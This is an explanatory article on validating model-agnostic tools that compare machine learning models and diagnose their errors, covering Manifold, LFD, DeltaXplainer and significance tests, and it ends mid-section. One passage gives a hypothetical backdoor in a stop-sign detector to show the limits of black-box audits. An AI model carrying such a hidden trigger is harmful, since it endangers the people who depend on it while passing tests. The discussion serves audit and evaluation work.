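# Validating model-agnostic tools that compare machine learning models and explain their errors

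## What a diagnostic tool claims and how the claim can be wrong

A model-agnostic diagnostic tool is software that examines a machine learning model using only its inputs and outputs. Engineers use such tools to learn where two models differ, on which inputs a model fails, and what in those inputs seems responsible. The answers can be wrong, and validating a tool means finding out how often and in what way.

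### Models, test data and averages

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that recognises stop signs, engineers collect photographs, label each one ("stop sign" or "no stop sign"), and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. They keep some labelled photographs out of training as test data and run the finished model on them. The share it labels correctly is its accuracy. Each input, whether a photograph, a row in a table or a piece of text, is called an instance.

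Accuracy is an average, so two models can have the same accuracy but make errors on different examples. For example, two hypothetical stop-sign detectors, A and B, might be tested on the same 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show snow.

| Photographs | Number | Wrong answers from A | Wrong answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| No snow | 900 | 10 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

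Detectors A and B are each 95% accurate on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show snow. On the snow photographs, A is right 60% of the time and B 95%. Both can be wrong on at most 5 snow photographs and 10 others, so exactly one of them is right on at least 70 photographs. A buyer in Norway and a buyer in Spain should probably choose differently, but overall accuracy doesn't help either of them decide. The snow photographs are called a slice, meaning a group of instances that share a describable property.

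Real models with equal accuracy can also fail on different cases. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 medical-image classifiers for each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design. Within a combination, the 50 differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In statistical tests, only two of the 1,000 models differed significantly in accuracy from the best model in their group. Yet the share of test cases on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% (blood cells, with one design) to 50% (breast ultrasound, with another). A case counts towards that share even if only one of the 50 models differs from the rest, so two models picked at random would disagree less often. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on models that predict reoffending,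 similarly cautions that many equally good models may exist and still overlap so much that they conflict far less than a worst-case analysis suggests.

Ordinary test data may also fail to reveal the difference. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that performed similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently under stress tests, each built to probe a particular required behaviour.

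### What input-output access gains and gives up

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for treating the model as a black box and extracting explanations afterwards. Engineers can then build whatever kind of model works best, replace it later without changing the tool, and compare the old and new models in the same format. The explanation can use units that people understand, such as words, even where the model itself works on strings of numbers. The approach also extends to closed models, such as a commercial language model whose owner sells its answers but keeps its internals private.

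Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that explanations of single predictions can contradict each other, because a flexible model may use a feature differently from one input to the next. They also conceded that it is hard to turn an explanation that comes from outside the model into a change to the model.

The more serious limitation is that these tools cannot detect anything that never shows in the outputs. Suppose detector A contains a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it ignore any stop sign with a yellow sticker. If no test photograph has the sticker, the test results cannot reveal the rule. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors test the ones they guess to be relevant. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule out failures without further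 assumptions. An outsider also cannot study a system's parts separately, such as a language model and the filter behind it.

However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box results have the advantage of reflecting how the system would behave in practice. Examining a model's internals does not currently provide certainty either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that behavioural tests show what models do but never how or why, yet none of the four common families of methods it rates for reading a model's internals meets all three of its standards (falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability). Outputs are a sensible thing to examine for a buyer who wants to know whether the car will stop, but they are a poor basis for promising that it always will.

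### Four things a tool can hand its user

Some tools compare two models by listing or plotting the instances on which one is right and the other wrong. One example is Manifold, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) built at the ride-hailing company Uber. *Manifold* introduced the term "symptom set" for the instances a user selects for diagnosis because a model's outputs on them look wrong. Other tools search one model's results for a slice of the data on which it fails unusually often.

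A feature attribution gives each feature of an input (a word, a patch of an image, a column in a table) a number for its influence on one prediction. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues use as their example, alters parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results close to that input. When one neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together led to that prediction. Someone who saw just the weight on "bad" would conclude that the network treats "bad" as a positive word. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does, and the example shows that a user can misread even a reasonably faithful explanation.

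The fourth output is a sentence about behaviour, such as "model B apologises more often than model A when a user points out a mistake". Tools for language models produce such sentences by model diffing, the automatic search for systematic differences in behaviour between two models. These tools often depend on an LLM judge, another language model used to check whether the sentence fits a given text.

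A diagnosis is a claim about where or why a model fails or differs from another, whether the tool's output states it or a user infers it from that output. The user's inference is important because some output needs interpretation. Manifold, for example, draws points on a screen, and a person has to identify them as "snow".

### Three claims inside one sentence

Suppose a tool leads its user to write, "Detector A fails on photographs taken in snow, because white patches on the sign hide its red." That sentence contains three claims. The existence claim is that A does worse on some group of photographs and would do so again on new ones. The description claim is that "taken in snow" is the right name for the group. The causal claim is that white patches produce the failure. Any of the three can be false while the other two are true.

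The claim that a failure exists can be wrong by chance. The tool may have had ten snow photographs, of which A got four wrong, while on 300 new ones A does as well as it does elsewhere. A tool that searches hundreds of groups will always find some that look bad by luck. The other claims can then hold only in a reduced form, because there is no failure left to explain. The photographs the tool set apart may really be the snowy ones, and white patches may really lower A's confidence, but not enough to make it err more often than usual.

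Even if the failure is real and white patches cause it, "taken in snow" may still describe the wrong group. Many winter scenes contain a clean sign, which A reads correctly, and in July A misses signs partly covered with white stickers. The right description is "signs partly covered in white". An operator who believed the original description would avoid using the car on winter days when it was safe and trust it near stickered signs in summer.

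A tool can also be right that A fails on images with snow but wrong about the cause. In A's training photographs, stop signs mostly stood beside a white line painted across the road, and A came to depend on the line. The line is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it (traffic lights have stop lines too). A fails when snow covers the line, so clearing the road fixes the error, while brushing snow off the sign does not.

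A similar case comes from medical imaging, where classifiers that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays perform unequally on men and women. Some researchers suspected that breast tissue was the cause, because it can leave the lung underexposed. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this by cropping the lower two fifths off every image, and the gap remained. The gap also went in opposite directions in two public datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a biological cause.

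Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, then found a better candidate explanation. Patients already being treated for a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The classifiers gave higher disease scores to images with a drain whether or not the disease was present, and drains were not equally common in men and women. On test data with the natural mix of drains, the male-female gap was clear (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand times). When the team made drains equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p > 0.1). This does not show that the gap was zero, and Olesen and colleagues name differences in the patients' other illnesses as a rival explanation that they did not pursue. Their slice-finding tool also uses the classifier's internals,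 so it is not model-agnostic. Still, their experiment makes drains a better-supported explanation than breast tissue, which another experiment counted against.

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) recreated the situation in four image and text datasets and tried repairs aimed at different groupings of the data. Repairs based on some groupings made the model worse than no repair did, so a real gap between two groups is not enough reason to build the repair around those groups.

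A wrong explanation can also become widely accepted. Researchers showed image classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane's outline filled with clocks. The classifiers tended to label the pictures by texture, and many people concluded that such networks rely on it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. The first experiment measures which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and the second measures how much accuracy it loses when a cue is missing. The loss is a better measure of reliance, although shuffling also makes a picture unusual in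 other ways.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of causal inference to sort such claims into three levels. The first level is that two things occur together, the second is that changing one changes the other, and the third is that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. The paper is about the insides of language models, but the rule also applies here. The first two claims about detector A are at the first level, and the claim about cause is at the second. "A would have got this photograph right without the snow" is at the third. Input-output tools have an advantage in testing this last claim because anyone can edit the photograph and run the detector again, but the edit has to remove the snow and nothing else.

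### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

User approval is the weakest evidence for a tool and doesn't establish any of the three claims. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people with an accurate classifier reported the same trust in it whether its explanations were truthful or random, although they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), participants preferred one style of explanation on a simplified stand-in task and the opposite style on the actual decision task, and their preferences did not reliably predict how well they performed. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) repeats the warning.

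A case study is a little better, because it shows that the tool can produce a plausible story about a real model. Zhang and colleagues supported Manifold with two case studies and feedback from ten practitioners, and they warn that an explanation may have no causal relationship with the symptom. A plausible story can still be wrong. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) stress in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an explanation that looks absurd may be a faithful account of an absurd model. Of the 312 papers they reviewed, all of which introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020, one in three relied on hand-picked examples alone and one in five tested with users.

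Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower figure for human testing, 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). They searched only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any study not mentioned there, and the figure is best read as a lower bound. A more worrying finding is that many of the 128 papers simply asked people whether the explanation seemed explainable.

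Engineers can check a tool's diagnoses by planting faults, which are failures or behaviours they deliberately build into a test model so that they know the correct diagnosis in advance. For example, they could mislabel the snow photographs in the training data and see whether the tool's output points to snow. The tool's discovery rate is the share of planted faults it finds, and its false discovery rate is the share of its reported findings that are false. If engineers plant 20 faults and the tool returns 25 findings, of which 15 each match a different fault and 10 are false, the discovery rate is 75% and the false discovery rate is 40%. Engineers also need negative controls, which are test cases with no fault or no difference, where a sound tool should report nothing. The simplest control is to compare detector A with an exact copy of itself. It remains uncertain whether natural faults resemble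 planted ones, because engineers can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

Planted faults test the tool, but they give little evidence about whether its current diagnosis of detector A is right. To check that, the user needs held-out data, which is kept back while the diagnosis is formed and used only to test it. The diagnosis "A fails in snow" can be tested as a forecast that A will get about 40% of new snow photographs wrong and about 1% of the rest. If the forecast is correct, the failure exists and the description picks out instances on which A does badly. The cause is still uncertain, because either the buried road line or the white patches would lead to the same forecast. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about the related practice of describing in words what a component inside a language model responds to. They say that even if a description predicts the component's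 activity on held-out text, that does not confirm its causal role.

The strongest of the five is a successful repair, in which the user acts on the diagnosis, retrains the model, and the failure goes away. But a repair can succeed even when the diagnosis is wrong. Programs that answer questions about pictures often guess from the wording of the question, and two repair methods trained them to give more weight to the image regions that people had marked as relevant. Accuracy on a hard test rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with one method and to 49.1% with the other. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with irrelevant regions and got 48.0% and 49.2%. Random regions worked just as well. The extra training had improved accuracy by making the programs rely less on habits learned from the training questions, not by teaching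 them to use the relevant regions.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such evaluations were unfair to the methods, because many questions in the training and test data lacked the visual information needed to answer them properly. This may well be a good defense of training on relevant regions, but a gain in accuracy alone still does not show that the diagnosis is correct. Showing that requires the comparison Shrestha and colleagues made between the repair that the diagnosis calls for and one that it does not.

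## Comparing two models instance by instance

The obvious way to compare two models is to run both on the same labelled data and see where their answers differ. Uber's tool Manifold plots this comparison for a person to interpret. Later tools train another model to predict where the two disagree, which makes the diagnosis easier to test.

Zhang and colleagues divide the work with Manifold into three phases. During inspection, the user looks for instances with suspicious outputs and forms a hypothesis about what is wrong. During explanation, she compares the features of those instances with those of others. During refinement, she uses what she learned to build a new version of the model and measures whether it does better. Only refinement tests the explanation, but it also takes the most work, because the user has to retrain the model and understand its inner workings well enough to change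 it sensibly.

### One model on each axis

Manifold's main view is a grid of small scatterplots, with a row for each pair of models and a column for each class. Suppose two models, A and B, have to decide whether Poe, Shelley or Lovecraft wrote a passage. In the Lovecraft plot, each point is one passage. Its horizontal distance from zero is the score A gave Lovecraft, and its vertical distance is the score B gave him. Scores are never negative, so the sign of each coordinate can show that model's final answer, positive for Lovecraft and negative for anyone else. Points are blue if Lovecraft wrote the passage and red if he didn't.

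| Quadrant | A's answer | B's answer | Blue points | Red points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, upper right | Lovecraft | Lovecraft | Both right | Both wrong |
| Q2, upper left | Someone else | Lovecraft | Only B right | Only A right |
| Q3, lower left | Someone else | Someone else | Both wrong | Both right |
| Q4, lower right | Lovecraft | Someone else | Only A right | Only B right |

For red points, "right" means only that the model did not answer Lovecraft. It may still have named the wrong author.

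A regression model predicts a number rather than a class, so Manifold plots each model's residual, the predicted value minus the actual one, on its own axis. If a model predicts 120 bicycle rentals in an hour and the actual number is 100, the residual is +20. Both models guessed too high for points in the upper right and too low for points in the lower left. The best predictions lie near the centre, whereas in the classification plot a point near the centre just has low scores.

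### From a symptom set to a ranked list of features

The user picks a symptom set by clicking on a quadrant or drawing a loop around some points. She might take the confident errors of one model that the other model avoided. Manifold then shows how each feature is distributed in that set and in a comparison group, and it can rank the features by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If P(x) is the share of the first group with the value x, and Q(x) is the share of the second group with that value, the divergence is

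D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all the values of the feature. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Stop-sign detector A from the earlier example made 50 errors, 40 of them (80%) on snow photographs. Of its 950 correct answers, 60 (6.3%) were on snow photographs. For the feature "snow", the divergence of the errors from the correct answers is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.063) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.937), or about 1.72. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a divergence of zero, so snow would rank above it.

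Swapping the two groups changes the divergence (to 1.29 here), so a tool has to use the same order every time. If some value occurs in the first group and never in the second, the divergence is infinite unless the program adds a small correction. Small samples nearly always differ slightly by chance, and features with many possible values differ more, so "hour of the day" can outrank "holiday" when neither matters. Because the ranking scores each feature separately, it can also miss errors that depend on a combination of features. If a detector failed on snowy days and clear nights but not on clear days or snowy nights, snow and darkness could each be equally common among its errors and its correct answers, and both would score zero.

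### What the complementarity score measures

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to reduce each plot to one number, so that a user can survey many pairs of models at once. If Q1 stands for the number of points in the first quadrant, and so on, and n for the number in the whole plot, the complementarity score is

(Q2 + Q4 − Q1 − Q3) / n.

The score runs from −1, if the models always agree, to 1, if they never do. A higher score should mean that the models complement each other and that combining their answers in an ensemble would help more.

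Consider a task with two classes and 1,000 instances.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 820 | 60 | 880 |
| A wrong | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

With only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. That happens on 100 of the 1,000 instances, so the score is (100 − 900) / 1,000 = −0.8. If the models disagree on a share d of the instances, the score is 2d − 1, so it is the disagreement rate on a different scale.

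The score therefore doesn't depend on whether the models are accurate. If the counts were swapped, so that both models were right on 80 instances and both wrong on 820, the score would still be −0.8. An ensemble that always picked the correct model when the two disagreed would get 920 instances right in the original table, but only 180 after the swap.

The score also does not depend on how the disagreements are split between the two models. If A alone were right on all 100 of them, the score would still be −0.8, but B would have nothing to add, because A would already be right wherever B was. Zhang and colleagues did consider this balance when they read their plots by eye. In one of their case studies, two models seemed worth combining because each outperformed the other on a similar number of instances, while a pair in which one model was mostly ahead did not.

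With more than two classes, the score can also count a disagreement as agreement. If A attributes a passage to Poe and B attributes it to Shelley, neither predicts Lovecraft, so the Lovecraft plot places the passage in Q3, which Zhang and colleagues label "Agree". Suppose the models' predictions differ on 30% of passages, spread evenly over the three possible pairs of authors. The true score would be −0.4, but each plot would show only 20% disagreement and a score of −0.6. With ten classes, eight of the ten plots would count any given disagreement as agreement. A similar problem would arise with regression, where a prediction one bicycle too high would count as agreeing with one a hundred too high. It is safer to count the instances on which the predictions differ and report that count with a table like the one above.

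### The word "old" and the bicycle forecasts

Zhang and colleagues tried Manifold on two public datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In one study, a data scientist built 12 models to identify who wrote different horror stories. She compared them by log loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. The best two were a neural network that processes words in order (0.479) and a naive Bayes model that uses word counts (0.489).

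She selected passages that the network had confidently misattributed to Lovecraft and that naive Bayes had attributed correctly. Most were by Poe. The most frequent word in the selection was "old", which is also frequent in Lovecraft. She concluded that "old" might be typical of Lovecraft without distinguishing the three authors, and that removing the word or giving it less weight might help.

Nobody tested this by retraining the network, and there are reasons to doubt it. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues say of the same chart that frequent Lovecraft words such as "old" are less frequent in the other two authors. If so, "old" does help to identify Lovecraft, and removing it could lose more correct answers than it gains. The network also received each word as a list of numbers, not as a count, so it has no separate weight for "old" to reduce. The study also lacks the most useful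 comparison group, the Poe passages that the network got right. If "old" is just as common in those, it can't explain the errors. An easy first test would have been to replace "old" with another word in the selected passages and run the network again.

In the same case study, Manifold draws an area above each author's column, which Zhang and colleagues say represents the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected passages and that author's passages. They conclude that the selected passages are most similar to Poe's because Poe's area is the *largest*, but by the standard definition the largest divergence means the least similarity. Their second case study and the documentation of the later open-source version use the standard reading. The conclusion about Poe may still be correct, since most of the passages were by Poe and the bars beside the chart reportedly supported it. The chart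 may have shown an inverted form of the divergence, or the text may describe it wrongly. Users of such a tool can check whether it shows a divergence by comparing a group with itself, which should give zero.

The other study forecast demand for rental bicycles and measured error with the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), which depends roughly on the ratio between the predicted and actual numbers. The user first dropped the counts of rentals by registered and by casual customers, because these two columns would have revealed the answer. She then trained five standard models. The best were gradient-boosted trees, with an error of 0.357, and a random forest, with 0.364. The other three had errors between 0.731 and 1.159.

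She compared the hours for which both of the best models predicted too high with the hours for which both predicted too low. The models share these errors, so she was not really using Manifold to explain a difference between them. Month, weather and season had low divergence, while hour, temperature and wind speed had high divergence. She made a new feature from each high-divergence one by replacing each value with the difference between the two groups at that value. For example, 5 p.m. became 103 and 6 a.m. became −69. She then trained a stacked model, which learns to correct the errors of earlier models, and the RMSLE fell from 0.357 to 0.341. This means a typical error fell from a factor of about 1.43 to about 1.41.

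That is a real attempt at the refinement phase, which the author study lacks. But the user stacked models and added new features at the same time. Stacking often reduces error without any new features, and Zhang and colleagues do not report a stacked model without them. They also don't report one with features made from month, weather and season, which the diagnosis had ruled out. If those features had worked as well, the gain would not be evidence for the ranking. It is also unclear whether the user built the new features from the same instances on which she measured the final error. That would matter because Zhang and colleagues mention that features they derived from finely divided groups tended to overfit, meaning they captured chance patterns in the training data.

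The rest of the evidence is feedback from two AI researchers, three data scientists and five engineers at the company. They all agreed that combining the results of two models in one display helped them find suspicious instances more efficiently. The negative half of the axes confused two of the data scientists at first, because it looked like negative probabilities. The interviewees had been involved in the project, and nobody gave them a task with a known answer or compared them with a group that used ordinary tools. Their feedback is good evidence that the display suits people who do this work, but it doesn't measure how often they reached a correct diagnosis with it. The case studies don't measure this either, because neither model had a known fault to find.

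### Manifold after 2018

Uber's teams went on to use a redesigned version without quadrants, which Lezhi Li, one of Zhang's co-authors, described in January 2019. It groups instances by the size of each model's error on them, using k-means, an algorithm that divides data into as many clusters as the user asks for. The display shows the spread of errors in each cluster.

Automatic clustering was a surprising choice, because the 2018 paper had argued against it on the grounds that users often couldn't tell why certain points belonged together. Clustering also makes validation harder. K-means returns four clusters when asked for four, even if the data have no natural groups, and clusters built from errors will differ in error by construction, so high error alone doesn't show that a cluster is a meaningful group.

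Li gave an example from Uber's food delivery service. A team had added features to a model that predicts delivery times, and overall performance barely changed. Manifold divided the test data into four clusters. The new model was slightly better in the cluster where the old model did worst, and the team took this as a sign that the features were valuable. That may be right, but two models that differ only by chance will also have some cluster where one looks better. The team could have checked by retraining the old model with a different random starting point and comparing it with the original in the same way.

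In another example, Uber's safety team wanted to know why a model missed some trips that led to incidents. The missed trips had low values on several features. The team then found that most trips without incidents also had low values on these features, and concluded that the model relied too heavily on them. This was a better use of the tool, because the extra comparison showed why the model might confuse the two kinds of trip. Li says new features or a separate model for such trips could help, but reports no results for either.

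Uber released the code in January 2020. The public version handled regression and two-class classification, and it ran inside Jupyter notebooks (Li, 2020, *Open Sourcing Manifold, a Visual Debugging Tool for Machine Learning*). Development seems to have stopped soon afterwards. As of early 2026, the JavaScript package had gone about six years without a release and had 51 downloads in the previous month, according to the *@mlvis/manifold* page on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. By mid-2024, the Python package's latest release was more than four years old (Ecosyste.ms, *mlvis*).

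Sources give different dates for the last change to Manifold's code. Ecosyste.ms gives February 2025, while *Repository Issues*, a listing from August 2026, gives March 2023. As of May 2025, Uber had not formally archived the project, which was still described as stable. This doesn't affect whether the method works, but anyone who wants to use Manifold today should expect to maintain the code themselves.

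### Training a model on the disagreements

Manifold's users have to find patterns in its plots themselves. In *Learning-From-Disagreement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used another model to find them. They worked at the payment company Visa, where one team often has to decide whether a new model should replace an old one without knowing what features either uses.

LFD ranks all instances by their scores from each of two models, A and B, and applies a cutoff, such as the top 15%. Instances above the cutoff count as "captured" by that model. LFD keeps the instances that only one model captured and separates the correct captures from the false alarms. For each set, it trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the instances that only A captured from those that only B captured. The discriminator's inputs are "meta-features", properties that the user thinks might matter, such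 as the number of links in an email. LFD then applies SHAP, a feature attribution method, to see which meta-features the discriminator relies on. This might show that B catches more spam than A among emails with many links.

This has two advantages over ranking features by divergence. The discriminator can pick up combinations of features, and low accuracy is a sign that it can't separate the two groups and shouldn't be interpreted. But LFD can only find explanations that use meta-features somebody proposed. It also doesn't learn from errors that both models make, like the 80 in the table above.

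Wang and colleagues began their evaluation with sanity checks. They used models that check whether merchants who call themselves restaurants really are restaurants, with data on about 3.8 million merchants. The experts who had built the models expected a recurrent network, which reads a merchant's history in sequence, to beat a tree-based model on merchants with many active days. They also expected a graph network, which uses information about related merchants, to beat the recurrent network when those related merchants were varied. LFD found both patterns. The experts had made predictions that could have failed, so this is better evidence than a plausible explanation given afterwards, but it is weaker than detecting a planted fault. The experts didn't know that their expectations were true, and they had chosen meta-features to look for these patterns.

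Other comparisons show how easily experts can explain a result once they have it. The recurrent network did better on the *less* active merchants than a convolutional network, which focuses on local patterns, and the experts found a reason for that too. When the task was to predict ad clicks, the recurrent network showed no special benefit from sequences, and the experts suggested that the sequences were too short. These explanations may all be true, but LFD did not test them.

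Wang and colleagues then tested whether LFD's ranking of meta-features helps to combine two models. They combined a logistic regression and a graph network that both predict clicks, and let the weight on each model vary with 15 meta-features. They chose the 15 using five different rankings. "Magnitude" is the usual ranking by average SHAP value. Three others use how consistent a meta-feature's effect is, how sharply it separates the two models, and how closely its values correlate with its SHAP values. "Overall" uses a weighted sum of these four measures. They fitted the weights on one day's data and tested on the next day's. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random click above a random non-click. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for log loss.

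| Model | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7392 | 0.4012 |
| Graph network | 0.7397 | 0.4001 |
| Ensemble, magnitude | 0.7455 | 0.4150 |
| Ensemble, consistency | 0.7446 | 0.4110 |
| Ensemble, contrast | 0.7469 | 0.3973 |
| Ensemble, correlation | 0.7452 | 0.3984 |
| Ensemble, overall | 0.7460 | 0.3975 |

All five ensembles had a better AUC than either model alone. Wang and colleagues say the ensembles were better on this day in general, but two of them had a worse log loss than both original models. The design still improves on the bicycle study, because the five ensembles differ only in how their meta-features were ranked, and the test data come from a later day. The study lacks an ensemble with 15 random meta-features and one with no meta-features, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed. Wang and colleagues had chosen the weights in "overall" from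 earlier work on the same dataset, yet the simpler "contrast" ranking beat it.

In another experiment they removed the 168 meta-features one by one, in 100 random orders and once in the order of the "overall" ranking, and retrained the discriminator each time. Five good meta-features were enough to train a good discriminator, while 28 poor ones did worse, so the method depends heavily on the user's ideas for meta-features. Eight experts also gave favourable opinions, but all were from the same research lab and four were co-authors. One expert pointed out a practical problem: LFD might favour model A for emails with many links and model B for emails with many capital letters, which gives no advice on an email with both.

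### Rules that can be scored on held-out data

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a direct test. Its tool, DeltaXplainer, labels each instance 1 if two classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. Each branch that ends in "disagree" becomes a rule, such as "salary above 170,825 and education level above 9.17". Because a rule picks out definite instances, anyone can check it on held-out data. Its precision is the share of the instances it covers where the models disagree, and its recall is the share of all disagreements that it covers.

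Rida and colleagues created differences between two models by altering the later part of a dataset, then training one model on the unaltered part and the other on the whole dataset. They scored the rules on the held-out 30% of the data. These are the results on electricity-market data, averaged over ten runs, when each rule had to cover at least 1% of the training instances.

| Change to the data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
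|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled feature values | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Fixed shift | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

A handful of rules caught most of the disagreements when the shift was large, but with slight noise the rules missed three quarters of them, and about half of the instances they marked as disagreements were wrong. The 95% accuracy with slight noise is misleading because the models rarely disagreed, so a tool that always answered "agree" would also score well.

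These scores measure whether the rules find the right instances, not whether they identify the cause. Only one example addresses the cause. Rida and colleagues shifted age, salary and education level in synthetic loan applications, and all four rules that DeltaXplainer produced used exactly those three features.

A description in ordinary language is harder to score, because someone has to turn it into a rule before its precision or recall can be measured. In *VERBA* (2025), for example, a language model receives a sample of rows with the outputs of two classifiers and explains in writing how the classifiers differ. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) also validates its method on pairs of models with known differences, but the method compares the models' internal representations and so is not model-agnostic.

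The DeltaXplainer study lacks a control for randomness in training. Its models were random forests, and two random forests trained on the same data would still disagree on some instances. Running the tool on such a pair would show how many rules it produces when the data have not changed.

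## Testing whether a difference between models is chance

In the two-class table in the previous section, model A got 880 of 1,000 instances right and model B got 860. Another 1,000 instances would have given slightly different counts, so the two models may be equally good. A significance test calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be by chance if they were.

### McNemar's test

If each model had answered its own separate set of 1,000 instances, the p-value would be 0.18, so the gap could easily be chance. With separate sets, one model could get easier instances by chance. A and B answered the same instances, so a paired test can compare their results on each one.

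The 820 instances that both models got right and the 80 that both got wrong don't favour either model. The evidence is in the other 100, of which A alone got 60 right and B alone got 40 right. If the models were equally accurate, each of these would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b for the first count and c for the second,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0,

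which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of all coin-toss results at least as uneven as 60 to 40, and gives about 0.057.

Only the first result is significant at the usual 5% level, but both results come from the same 100 instances, so they shouldn't lead to opposite conclusions. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven about one time in twenty, so this is moderate evidence that A is better. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead, about zero to four percentage points, is more informative.

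The exact version is also too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. At the 5% level, the average rate was 2.0% for the exact test and 4.3% for the chi-squared version, though the latter sometimes rose slightly above 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. Here it gives a p-value of 0.046. Analysts should choose a version before they see the results.

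Accuracy figures alone are not enough to run the test, because the same accuracies, here 88% and 86%, can give very different p-values. If B had made all of A's 120 errors and 20 more, the split would be 20 to 0 and the p-value below 0.0001. If the models had no errors in common, the split would be 140 to 120 and the p-value 0.21.

*DRBENCHER* (2026) applies the test to language models that had to look up facts and calculate with them. On 268 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243). GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, significantly lower than Opus (p < 0.001).

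Language models add another source of chance, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a gap between two models must be to be significant at the 5% level on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when each model solves about half of them. The gap must be 11 percentage points in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired test. If each model's score on a problem is averaged over many attempts, a paired test typically needs a gap of 2 to 4 points.

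A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two models are equal, but an equivalence test can support that claim. The analyst decides in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. For A and B the interval is about 0.4 to 3.6 points, so they would pass with a margin of four points but fail with a margin of three.

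Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that establishing equivalence between training methods can require many training runs. In an earlier experiment with two runs per method, the average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not establish equivalence within 0.01. They calculate that two runs per method gave the test only about a 3% chance of doing so. For an 80% chance, each method would have needed 12 runs, even if the methods were exactly equal.

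### Error consistency

McNemar's test compares how many errors two models make, but doesn't measure whether they make the same ones. The complementarity score from the previous section doesn't measure this well either, because two accurate models will agree on most instances even if their errors are unrelated.

Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this. It is a standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, applied to whether each model is right or wrong:

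κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

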